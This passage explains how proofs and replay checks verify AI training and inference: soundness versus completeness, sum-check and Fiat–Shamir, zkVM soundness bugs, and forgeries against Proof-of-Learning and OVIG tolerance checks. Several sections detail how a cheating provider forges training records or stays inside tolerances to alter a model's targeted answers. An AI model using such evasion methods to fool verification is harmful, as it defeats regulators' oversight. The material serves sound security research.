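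A system can satisfy completeness without being sound. Melissaris and colleagues report that earlier proofs of training and inference had soundness gaps that let a cheating provider depart from the correct computation. Completeness can still hold despite such gaps because it covers only honest providers, whom the gaps need not affect.

### When only completeness has a proof

Outside cryptographic proofs, a designer may prove that honest runs pass but have much weaker evidence that dishonest runs fail, sometimes only experiments with particular attacks. Suppose a designer notices that the error falls in a characteristic way during honest training, and builds a check that accepts every record with this pattern. The check rejects all fifty false records the designer invents, but a cheat who knows the pattern may still be able to write a record that fits it. *SciCheck* acknowledges that statistics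 alone cannot show that anyone computed the submitted run, so it also re-runs parts of the training.

In other cases, the support depends on conditions that may not hold. *OVIG* assumes, among other things, that the provider cannot predict which parts of the run the committee will check, and that whoever sets the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable differences does so honestly. If a provider could predict the selection, it could do those parts correctly and cheat elsewhere. If somebody set the boundary too wide, the committee could follow its instructions and still accept false results. An honest provider would pass in both situations, so its passing would not show that the conditions had failed.

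Liu and Sharma prove a limit on cheating, but their practical system adds an engineering assumption. An obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine signs the training records, and they assume that the trainer cannot imitate or alter this program without invalidating the records. A trainer who managed to do so could sign false records, though honest trainers' records would still be valid.

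## What soundness adds, and why honest tests do not show it

Soundness is a condition on the same verifier program, V, for the case where the statement is false. If s is the soundness error, the condition is:

For every false statement x and every prover P\*, Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P\*] ≤ s

Completeness concerns only the prescribed prover, P, but soundness must hold against any program P\*, including programs nobody has thought of yet. Whoever writes P\* may also study V's program first, since only V's random choices stay hidden until V makes them.

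The soundness error s bounds the success probability of even the best attack. If a designer tries 100 ways of cheating and they all fail, but a 101st would always work, the soundness error is still 1. Tests therefore give much less evidence about soundness than about completeness, because a cheating prover will look for an attack the designer didn't try.

### Arguments and knowledge

Some systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call this *computational soundness*, and strictly speaking such a system is an *argument* rather than a proof. A system that relies on short digests can offer nothing stronger. There are far more possible data collections than the 2²⁵⁶ values of a 256-bit digest, so many collections share a digest. A prover with unlimited time could find two of them and swap one for the other. With a good hash function, finding such a pair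 by trial takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any real company could make.

Shared digests also create a problem with the statement being proved. Suppose the company claims, "There is a data collection with this digest on which the declared procedure produces this model." Because so many collections share each digest, the claim may well be true even if the company trained on something else and nobody has ever seen a collection that fits. A perfectly sound system could therefore accept the claim, but the regulator wants to know that the company has such a collection.

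*Knowledge soundness* covers this. It requires an efficient algorithm, the *extractor*, that can recover a valid witness from any prover with a real chance of passing. The extractor may run the prover, rewind it to an earlier point and run it again. A protocol that Claus Schnorr presented in 1989 shows how this works. The prover claims to know a number w for which 2ʷ leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23. (The answer is 7.)

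1. The prover picks a random number r, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c.
3. The prover replies with z = r + cw, reduced modulo 11 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The verifier accepts if 2ᶻ and 8 × 13ᶜ leave the same remainder when divided by 23.

If the challenge is 2, the reply is 6. The extractor then rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent 8 and gives it the challenge 5, and the prover replies 5. Subtracting the first reply from the second eliminates r and leaves 3w = −1 modulo 11, so w is 7. Any prover that can answer two challenges could compute w the same way. A real verifier cannot rewind the prover and sees only one reply, which does not reveal w.

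Many recent systems are SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). Their proofs are short, the prover sends each one in a single message, and knowledge soundness holds against provers with limited computing power.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990, and many current proof systems are built on it. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones, and the verifier checks the claim without adding up the values. Goldreich's protocol for logical formulas uses the sum-check protocol.

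The example polynomial is g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy. Its values at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true sum is 9. All arithmetic is modulo 101, though no number in the table below gets that large.

1. The prover sends a formula for a line, which it claims is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). This is the sum with x left open.
2. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random challenge between 0 and 100 and works out the line's value there, which becomes the new claim.
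3. The prover sends a second line, which it claims is g with x set to the challenge and y left open.
4. The verifier checks that this line's values at 0 and 1 add up to the new claim. It picks another random challenge, calculates g at the two challenges itself, and accepts if the second line gives the same value.

Here are two runs, both with the challenges 4 and 3:

| | True claim: the sum is 9 | False claim: the sum is 16 |
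|---|---|---|
| First line | 5X + 2 | 6X + 5 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 5 + 11 = 16 |
| Value at the challenge 4 | 22 | 29 |
| Second line | 14Y + 4 | 21Y + 4 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 18 = 22 | 4 + 25 = 29 |
| Value at the challenge 3 | 46 | 67 |
| Verifier's own value for g(4, 3) | 46, accepts | 46, rejects |

The correct first line is 5X + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so a prover that claims 16 has to send a different line. Two different lines agree at one point at most, so the prover's line gives a wrong value at the verifier's challenge unless the challenge happens to be that point. Here it gives 29 instead of 22. The prover then needs a false second line to support the 29, and faces the same risk again. At the end the verifier calculates one value of g itself and rejects the false claim.

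A cheating prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each round, so the soundness error is below 2%. Real systems use a much larger range of numbers. For a polynomial of this kind in 40 variables, with arithmetic modulo a prime near 2¹²⁸, the error is about 10⁻³⁷. The sum would have more than a trillion terms, but the verifier would only check 40 short messages and calculate one value of g. An honest prover passes whatever the challenges are.

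### Why the challenge has to come last

Suppose the prover knew in advance that the first challenge would be 4. It could claim a sum of 16 and send the line 4X + 6. The line's values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 10, which add up to 16, and its value at 4 is 22, which is correct. Every later claim would then be true, so the prover could follow the protocol honestly from there and the verifier would accept the false sum. Of the 101 lines whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 16, only this one has the correct value at 4, so a prover that must choose its line before seeing the challenge has to guess the challenge.

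A live exchange is often impractical, though, and its transcript may not convince anyone else. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to remove the verifier's messages. The prover calculates each challenge itself by hashing the statement and everything it has sent so far. In the example, it would hash the polynomial, the claimed sum of 16 and its first line to get the first challenge. Changing that line would produce a different, unpredictable challenge. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later by recomputing the hashes.

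With the Fiat–Shamir method, however, a prover working alone can keep trying new lines until one produces a convenient challenge. With 101 possible challenges, that would take about a hundred attempts, and nobody would see the failures. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, a prover making a trillion attempts per second would need about 10¹⁹ years. Soundness therefore depends on the prover's limited computing power and the unpredictability of the hash function, so the method turns even an unconditionally sound proof into an argument.

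The hash also has to cover every value from the prover that affects the verifier's checks. If the software leaves one out, the prover can choose that value after calculating the challenge.

### When a cryptographic assumption fails

An honest prover never has to do anything that is assumed to be infeasible, so a broken assumption usually threatens only soundness, as in the earlier case of two files with the same digest. After such a break, a regulator would still see honest companies pass at the same rate, and forged proofs would look like genuine ones.

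The failure also affects how the regulator should treat old proofs. A proof is still good evidence if the regulator received it before anyone could have exploited the weakness. If it arrived later, an old date on the file doesn't help, because the company could have forged the proof and backdated it. The regulator therefore needs its own record of when each proof arrived.

In unusual cases, completeness can depend on an assumption. An honest prover might fail on a few rare inputs that the designer assumes nobody can find. Anyone who learned how to find them could slip one into an honest company's data and make its proof fail. Soundness doesn't always need an assumption. In the live version of the sum-check example, the verifier picks its own challenges and calculates g itself, so no discovery in cryptography could weaken its soundness.

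On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses that researchers at the two companies had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies name no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, but those standards cover encryption and digital signatures, not proofs of computation. The statement therefore supports no conclusion about whether any proof system is secure.

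### Six systems that accepted honest proofs

Software can be unsound even when every cryptographic assumption holds. *Unfaithful Claims*, published by the security firm OtterSec in March 2026, describes flaws in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Most are *zkVMs* (zero-knowledge virtual machines), which let a prover show that a given program produced a given output without revealing its private inputs.

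All six accepted honest proofs, but a dishonest prover could also get false claims accepted. In each case, the software calculated challenges before it had fixed all the values that the prover was claiming. To show how serious this was, OtterSec invited readers to prove that they had a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. No counterexample exists, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

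OtterSec reported the flaws between September and December 2025, and the developers have fixed all of them. Four teams took about a week or less, while Expander took roughly three months and Ceno four. The fixes needed only one or two lines of code.

The developers' own tests had not caught this flaw. OtterSec points out that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, and integration tests, which check that the pieces work together, both run the honest prover. An honest prover calculates its values correctly and does not adjust them once it has the challenge, so its proofs pass whether or not the flaw is there, no matter how many tests are run.

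Developers also test software by changing values at random (*fuzzing*), but this is unlikely to expose such a flaw. In the sum-check example, a prover that knows the challenge can choose from 101 lines, only one of which works. A random choice would find it about 1% of the time. If there were 2¹²⁸ possibilities, random testing would practically never find the right one, though a cheating prover could calculate it directly.

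OtterSec also blames the way researchers publish protocols. Papers usually describe a live exchange, in which the verifier sends its challenge after receiving the prover's message, and prove soundness for that version. Programmers must then work out which values to hash, often without fully understanding the protocol. They may leave some out to save time, or assume that another part of the system handles them. The resulting software can then be unsound even though the soundness theorem is correct.

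Thaler, a research partner at a16z crypto, the investment firm that built Jolt, had warned of this before OtterSec found the flaw. In the firm's *Getting the bugs out of SNARKs*, he wrote that zkVM software was almost certainly full of bugs, and that proving Jolt's core protocol sound would not be enough without similar work on its commitments and its use of Fiat–Shamir. Although an honest user needs both the prover and the verifier to work, he noted that security depends only on the verifier's code, which can be much simpler than the prover's.

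### A valid proof from a faulty program

A sound verifier can still accept a misleading proof if the program behind the proof has a bug. Google's Quantum AI group designed a quantum circuit for a key step in breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, and wanted to show how efficient the circuit was without revealing it. The group wrote a program that simulates a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources used. It then ran the program in SP1, a zkVM made by Succinct Labs, and published the proofs.

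In April 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's results. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, Google's two circuits needed at least 1,175 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates, operations that are hard to carry out on quantum hardware. The new proof listed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but the firm's circuit contained almost six million of them. The circuit also broke a basic rule of quantum computing, so it would not have worked on a quantum computer.

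Trail of Bits had found flaws in Google's program, not broken SP1's cryptography. The program failed to check its private input properly and so could miscount a circuit's operations. It did run on Trail of Bits' input and report zero Toffoli gates, so the statement that SP1 proved was true. Soundness only prevents a verifier from accepting false statements. But readers would have taken the proof to mean that an extraordinarily efficient quantum circuit existed.

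Google's unpatched verification software accepted the proof, and nothing in the proof showed that it was forged. Google has since repaired the program, and Trail of Bits stresses that the flaws do not affect Google's scientific claims. The group's honest circuits had passed, as they should, but those results could not show how the program would handle a dishonest one.

### What computer-checked proofs cover

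A theorem can cover every possible prover, which testing cannot do, so developers have begun to write soundness proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the proof. A reader still has to trust the kernel and examine the theorem's wording and assumptions, but doesn't have to follow the proof itself.

How far a zkVM's proofs can be trusted depends heavily on which theorem its developers prove. A zkVM such as SP1 records a computation as tables of numbers, with a row for each instruction the processor executes, and uses equations called *constraints* to define which rows are valid. An SP1 proof is reliable only if the verifier accepts only when the constraints hold, the constraints force each instruction to run correctly, and the instructions fit together into one continuous run.

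The Lean proofs for SP1 concern individual instructions. The security firm Nethermind began this work with Succinct, and Nethermind's *Proof-of-Concept Formal Verification of SP1 zk chips* (2025) describes how they translated constraints into Lean and compared them with a specification. In October 2025 the two companies announced that they had verified 62 instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examined the proofs and counted 51 that were complete and correct.

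The theorem for addition is typical. If a row satisfies the constraints and matches the state of the machine before the instruction, then the state afterwards is the one the official processor specification prescribes. The theorem assumes that the constraints hold and does not show that the verifier would reject a proof if they didn't, so a flaw like the ones OtterSec found could exist even if all 51 proofs are correct. The developers also assume that the instructions connect properly, that memory stays consistent between instructions, and that their translation into Lean is accurate.

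Some of the 11 other instructions had no theorem or an unfinished proof. One had a finished proof, but a copying error made its theorem assume that a certain number was both 0 and 1. Lean correctly accepted the proof, since anything follows from a contradiction, but the proof established nothing about the instruction, which turned out to be sound once the error was fixed. Four theorems about loading two or four bytes from memory used a specification for loading a single byte. An AI-assisted review found these mistakes by comparing each theorem with what it was supposed to establish.

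Gunton also describes a completeness bug, which the soundness proofs were not meant to catch. SP1 passed 62 of 64 standard compatibility tests. One of the two failures involved a jump instruction. The specification requires the processor to set the last bit of the target address to zero, but SP1 left this step out, so its prover crashed on some valid programs. An honest user could not have proved a true claim about running one of those programs. Ordinary tests found the bug because honest programs can trigger it. Succinct fixed it in its next release.

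Knowledge soundness also needs separate work. zkSecurity's *Comparison of formal verification frameworks for arithmetic circuits* notes that none of the projects it covers seems to show that the prover has access to a solution of the constraints. The projects deal only with whether solutions exist.

Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced an answer, using 70 to 95 times the usual computation. It runs about 2,000 sum-checks for each answer and relies on the BLAKE2 hash function. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that formal proofs in Lean make up 95.2% of the published files, almost 400 megabytes, and that Claude did most of the work.

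The amount of Lean code does not determine how much of the system the theorems cover. A theorem that ruled out the kind of flaw OtterSec found would have to include the Fiat–Shamir step and apply to the verifier program that people run. It would also need an assumption about BLAKE2, since nobody has proved that it or any similar function is hard to break. Lean can check only that soundness follows from that assumption.

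Writing such proofs has become much easier. Thaler thought it quite possible that five years later nobody would have strong confidence in any fast zkVM. That was before Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Claude has also formalized the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal considers the formalization strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review.

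Checking that a theorem states the right thing is still difficult. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could use a program to compare the statement with the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. A new proof system has no standard statement to compare with, and its soundness theorem has to describe the verifier, the hash function and everything a cheating prover might do. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that formal proofs in cryptography are highly sensitive to how people formulate the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts.

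Lean's kernel is a verifier too, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug. Such a bug can make Lean accept a false theorem without affecting correct proofs, so mathematicians could use the software for years without noticing the bug.

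## Replay checks that must tolerate rounding differences

The sum-check protocol uses exact whole numbers, so any mismatch shows that something went wrong. A replay check repeats the training on ordinary hardware, which rounds its results, so two honest runs of the same step can end in slightly different weights. The verifier therefore has to decide how much difference to allow.

### Why two honest runs differ

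Training hardware uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the 1, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

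GPUs, the chips that do most training, split a long sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and then combine the results. Different GPU models split and combine sums differently, and a single chip may do so differently between runs. Each training step contains a huge number of these sums.

An exact test can then reject correct work. In Freivalds' check, let A be the single row (1, 1), and let B have the rows (1, 0.004) and (0, 0.004). The product C is (1, 0.008), which the three-digit machine computes exactly. If the verifier draws r = (1, 1), it computes Cr as 1 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. To compute A(Br), it first adds the entries in each row of B, which gives 1.00 and 0.004, and their sum rounds to 1.00. The two results differ, so the verifier rejects an honest prover.

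Rounding can also hide an error. With the same r, the false product (1, 0.004) passes because Cr is also 1.00. But this takes a coincidence, and the vector (0, 1) would expose the error. Completeness fails before soundness does, because matrices with thousands of rows produce small disagreements almost every time, even when the prover is honest.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how these differences grow during training. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labeled images, and repeated the training with the same initial weights and batches. They then compared the error with the distance between two models trained from different initial weights. The largest error was about 0.1% of this distance when they replayed one step at a time, but about 95% when they replayed the whole run of 78,000 steps, so the repeat was almost as far from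 the original as an unrelated model would be.

Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut the error from 95% to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. With a larger network, they did not reduce the error. A replay check therefore has to start from a saved state and cover only a short stretch of training. Even then, the verifier cannot check the result by comparing hashes, because the slightest difference in the weights produces a completely different hash.

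### Choosing a tolerance

The usual repair is a tolerance, d. The verifier measures the distance between its replayed weights and the recorded ones, and accepts if the distance is at most d. The following numbers are made up for illustration. They show what might happen if a verifier checked 1,000 honest steps and 1,000 steps that a designer had altered in various ways:

| Tolerance d | Honest steps rejected | Altered steps accepted |
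|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998 | 0 |
| 1 | 310 | 4 |
| 2 | 46 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 75 |
| 5 | 0 | 240 |

A higher d rejects fewer honest steps but admits more altered ones. No row has a zero in both columns, because some altered steps differ from the replay by less than some honest steps do.

The first column is a fair estimate of how often honest steps will fail under similar conditions, but the second covers only the alterations the designer tried. A cheating prover who knows that d is 3 can keep every deviation at 2.9, and the verifier will accept all 1,000 altered steps.

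A tolerance also limits the verifier to concluding that the recorded weights lie within d of the replayed ones, not that the trainer computed the step exactly as declared. Because each replay starts from recorded weights, a cheating trainer can deviate by up to d at every step. If it always deviates in the same direction, the deviations can total up to 10,000d over 10,000 checked steps.

The same problem arises if a trainer reports different data from what it used. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w times x. Its update depends on the gradient (wx − y)x. If w is 1, the data points x = 2, y = 5 and x = 3, y = 5 both give a gradient of −6, so even an exact replay could not show which one the trainer used. For linear regression, *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that such perfect substitutes form a set of measure zero, so a randomly drawn point has zero probability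 of being one. In this example, the substitutes lie on a curve. A tolerance widens that curve into a narrow band, which a random point can fall within.

A verifier's ability to notice such substitutions in practice depends on how their errors compare with honest rounding errors. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compares the errors of forged records with those of honest replays. The two were closest when training used a low-precision number format and the forger replaced one hundredth of a batch. The forged errors were then either about as large as the honest ones or roughly ten times larger. Forging was harder early in training, when individual examples have large gradients. A forger also has to replace an example every time it appears in the run. A tight tolerance could therefore catch many substitutions, but low-precision arithmetic makes it harder to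 set one.

### Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues proposed their scheme so that the owner of a stolen model could prove they had trained it, and a client could check training it had paid someone else to do. They wanted a method that would leave the training procedure unchanged and add little overhead, so they avoided cryptographic proofs of the computation.

The trainer saves the weights every k steps. It also records which data went into each batch, a digest of those data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and can publish a time-stamped signature.

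The verifier first examines the initial weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether they fit the declared distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The verifier then finds the largest changes between saved states in each pass through the data, replays those stretches, and accepts if every result lies within the tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest updates tend to be small, while a record pieced together from two unrelated runs has a large change where they join.

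The tolerance must be larger than the error from an honest replay and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues suggest calibrating it in advance for the hardware, the network and the data, and note that the law could set an acceptable range. With a suitable tolerance, honest trainers pass, which is the scheme's completeness property.

For security, they considered four kinds of forgery by someone who has the finished model but not the record of its training:

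- an exact copy of the original record
- a different but valid record that ends in the same model
- an invalid record that nevertheless passes the check
- a valid record for a modified model that performs equally well

They aimed to make every forgery take at least as much computation as honest training. Soundness instead limits how often a false claim can pass, however much computation the cheat uses. They did not prove that their scheme meets their goal. They tried several forgeries, which failed, and conjectured that reconstructing a run backwards by numerical methods always takes at least as much computation as training. The conjecture covers only that family of methods.

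### Forged records and the missing model of noise

In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues reported forged records that passed the check and took less work to produce than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this result depended on settings that the verifier controls. In one experiment, the check allowed the weights to differ by 10% after 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues made both the tolerance and the interval ten times smaller, the forgery method no longer worked.

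The group, which included all seven of the original scheme's authors, went on to break the scheme more thoroughly. One of its forgeries exploited the fixed tolerance and passed even when the verifier replayed every update in the record. Another exploited the rule of checking the largest updates first. Both took only a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. Honest records still passed, so the forgeries did not affect completeness.

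Fang and colleagues then asked whether a better tolerance could solve the problem. They proved that, under mild conditions, there is a smallest tolerance for each step that lets the verifier accept a required share of honest steps. For any given mix of forgeries, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forged steps below a set limit. If the largest is below the smallest, no tolerance meets both requirements. In the made-up table, rejecting at most 5 honest steps requires a d above 2, and accepting at most 50 altered steps requires a d below 3. Whether any d between 2 and 3 meets both requirements depends on how the distances are distributed in that range.

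To find the smallest tolerance, the verifier has to know how an honest prover's rounding errors are distributed at that step. The distribution varies with the current weights, training settings, software and hardware, and nobody has a model that predicts it. A best tolerance exists, but without such a model nobody can calculate it or prove that a proposed rule achieves it. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust version of the scheme requires a better understanding of how deep networks train.

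The second requirement is even harder to specify because it depends on an assumption about which forgeries a cheating prover will submit, and a cheating prover who knows the tolerance will not choose them at random from a fixed distribution.

Better rules are still possible despite these results. Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update. With a fixed tolerance of 1, a recorded update of length 0.1 could point in the opposite direction to the replayed one and still pass. Under their rule, the difference between the recorded and replayed updates must be smaller than the shorter update, so their directions must differ by less than 60 degrees. The rule stopped every forgery known at the time, but they could not show that it was optimal or that it would stop new ones.

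Another approach is to remove the rounding differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024 that the trainer record how its machine rounded, so that the verifier can reproduce the same numbers and needs no tolerance. But the records are large, and *OVIG* estimates that this method would require about 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer as its own.

### A repair that compares rival claims

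Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, objected that designers had relied on intuition and experiments to tell honest records from forged ones. They tried to describe classes of forgery instead. A forger can produce the sequence of weights through manipulated training, or invent the weights and then look for an explanation. In either case, the forger can manipulate the training program or the data, which gives four classes.

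Chang and colleagues assume that a forger cannot train the model with less computation than the honest trainer used, except by using the stolen model. They also assume that finding data to produce a particular update takes more computation than computing an update from given data. From these assumptions, they proved that if a forger uses genuine data but manipulates the training program, the weights in the forged record contain less information about the data than those in an honest record.

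The proposed repair uses this difference without requiring access to the training data. The verifier constructs a small set of artificial images that would move the weights along roughly the recorded path, then trains new models on these images and tests them on real ones. Artificial images built from a genuine record should retain more of the useful information in the original data, so the new models should be more accurate. When several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim of the party whose record leads to the highest accuracy.

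In tests with three image-recognition networks and two datasets, the honest record always led to higher accuracy than the forgeries when the verifier used the largest number of artificial images. The margin was sometimes small, and in the closest case the honest record's accuracy was only 1.07 times that of the best forgery. With too few images, a forged record could lead to much higher accuracy than the honest one.

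The theorem covers more than a list of known forgeries, but the verifier measures the accuracy of the new models as a substitute for the quantity in the theorem. Chang and colleagues say that a strict security proof of an implementation is still missing, and that large language models would pose further difficulties. The repair also suits ownership disputes better than regulation, because a company reporting to a regulator usually has no rival claimant. The regulator would then have to decide how much accuracy is enough, which brings back the problem of choosing a tolerance.

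### *OVIG*'s boundary on gradients

*OVIG* keeps the tolerance but measures differences between gradients instead. The verifier replays a stretch of training, then computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once at its own final weights and once at the provider's. It compares the two gradients number by number and uses percentiles of the differences, such as the median and the maximum, rather than a single distance.

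A check that uses only Euclidean distance can miss a large change to a single value. A thousand differences of 1 give the same distance as one difference of about 31.6 and 999 zeros. The first pattern looks like rounding, while the second might be an attempt to alter something specific. Percentiles distinguish the two, since every difference is 1 in the first pattern and all but one are 0 in the second.

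The allowed range for each percentile comes from honest runs. The designers repeated the same training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and recorded the largest differences. In use, they multiply these differences by three as a safety margin.

Without the margin, a check with limits set from 100 honest steps rejected at most 13 of the next 3,000 honest steps (0.433%). With the margin, when limits from one setup were used in another, the average rejection rate was 0.055%. The highest rate was 1.1%, when limits from a set of mathematics problems were used on a set of general instructions. In the opposite direction, the check rejected nothing.

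These rates apply to a single step or stretch, so the chance of failure grows over an audit. In one recommended configuration, the committee checks 25 stretches. If failures were independent, an honest provider would fail about 1.4% of audits at the average rate and about 24% at the worst. The 1.1% figure therefore understates the risk that an honest provider fails an audit when a client reuses old limits for new data.

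The designers then tested five classes of attack and reported a 0% success rate for each. Four involved skipping or changing work: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than promised, and altering the input data. The check rejected every altered stretch, and in most cases the differences were more than a thousand times the allowed limits.

In the fifth class, the provider knows the limits and stays inside them while trying to change particular answers of the model. The verifier accepts these deviations, so success means changing those answers. With no check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted answers in a language model with four billion weights and all of them in two other models. When the attack stayed inside the limits, it changed none. This is evidence that the accepted deviations did not let the provider change the targeted answers,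 but the provider still departed from the declared training without being caught.

A check based on a single distance, like the one in Proof-of-Learning, becomes easier to fool over longer stretches, because honest differences grow and the tolerance has to grow with them. For the same language model, the attack never succeeded against the distance check when the verifier replayed one step at a time, but always succeeded when it replayed 2,000 steps at a time. The attack failed against *OVIG*'s limits at every length tested. Longer stretches let the provider save fewer states; in *OVIG*'s example, going from one step to 2,000 reduced storage from about 90 terabytes to 46 gigabytes.

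The check added 14.3% to the computation of an unverified run when fine-tuning a small part of the language model, with 5% of the stretches checked and 2,000 steps in each stretch. This excludes the one-time computation needed to set the limits.

*OVIG* states that it "does not aim to detect every deviation". It targets deviations that show up in the gradients and excludes attacks on the optimizer state. The paper also warns that the limits may no longer hold if the model, software or hardware changes substantially.

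### A theorem about all provers and a list of failed attacks

A soundness theorem would cover every possible prover, but *OVIG*'s experiments test five classes of attack. If an attack fails in each of 200 independent trials, its success rate is probably below 1.5%, but this is no evidence about attacks outside those five classes. Proof-of-Learning had also withstood every forgery its designers tried, and others broke it about a year later.

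Such a check is still worth using. Cryptographic proofs take too much computation for routine training of large models, so the practical alternative to a replay check is often to test the finished model, which can miss a great deal. In one of *OVIG*'s experiments, a provider changed all ten of its targeted answers in an image model, while the model's overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points. A replay check can catch many hardware faults and a provider who skips work to save money. That may be enough for a client who is mainly worried about skipped work.

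Cryptography also relies on failed attacks. People trust standard hash functions because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. But the assumption about a hash function is short and precise, and attackers have a reason to test it because thousands of systems depend on it. The corresponding assumption about a replay check involves the network, data, software and chips, and it may need testing again whenever one of them changes. If a developer had a lot to gain from a false record, a regulator would want to see outsiders attack the check, with full knowledge of its limits, before relying on it.

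## Audits that check only a sample of the training run

A cryptographic proof of a training step needs no tolerance, but proving every step of a large run would take far more computation than the training itself. An auditor can instead ask for proofs of only some steps, chosen at random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed an audit of this kind in June 2026. It covers *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and for now works only for *dense* models, which use all their weights on every piece of text.

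By one estimate, proving one full training step of a model with 405 billion weights would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would then cost about $1.4 billion, while training the model cost about $100 million. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) mentions folding, a technique that combines the proofs of single steps into one certificate for the whole run. The certificate covers every step, but someone still has to produce a proof for each one.

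### The company's own record

Before training, the company commits to its data, its initial weights and a specification of the training run. The specification lists every operation in a step, how the hardware rounds, and the random seed that determines which data go into which batch. The auditor sees only a digest of the specification, so the model's design stays secret.

The auditor then picks random items from the committed data, and the company must prove that it ran one full step on them, starting from the committed weights. The company cannot prepare this *genesis proof* in advance, because the auditor picks the items after the digest is public. The proof ties the specification to a real computation, but only for one step.

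At every training step, the company hashes six intermediate results in each of the 126 layers. The resulting 756 digests cover about 35 gigabytes of numbers. The company links the digests into a chain, so changing an old one would change everything after it in the chain.

If the auditor later challenges a step, the company loads the weights from just before it, repeats the step on its own GPUs, and passes the results to a zkVM. A public checking program inside the zkVM checks that the results match the published digests, then recalculates a random sample of the results. Recalculating all of them would take roughly 100,000 times as much work.

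### Why the auditor needs an independent record

All of these digests come from the company. They stop it from changing its record later, but it could still publish digests that agree with one another and describe a computation its cluster never ran.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the auditor to install a *network tap*, a device that copies and hashes the traffic between the machines in the cluster. Their smallest example is a model with two layers on two machines. The first machine sends its layer's output to the second, which later sends back a gradient, and the tap hashes both messages. If the auditor challenges a number in the first layer's output, the company's record of that number has to match the tap's. To pass with an invented record, the company would have had to send matching messages across its network during the run.

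Leaving out the tap would not affect completeness, but it would make invented records harder to detect.

The tap is also one of the least developed parts of the design. It cannot capture traffic between chips inside the same machine. The standard communication software has no stable format, so nobody can yet reliably match the bytes on the wire to the numbers in the company's record. The security analysis does not resolve what happens if the company tampers with the tap or gets help from whoever runs it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect taps between servers to be easier to build than taps on individual chips, but warn that they reveal less.

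An auditor could also monitor only the links between the data center and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for those links that does not require the auditor and the company to trust the same chip. A passive optical splitter copies the signal that carries digests of the traffic to the auditor, so the company can check that the signal carries nothing else. The device is meant to stop a company from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but it does not directly prevent the company from doing that work. The paper leaves taps inside the cluster to a later paper. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, says that training traffic has such high data rates that a tap may have to record only random samples of it.

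### A seed that stays secret until the record closes

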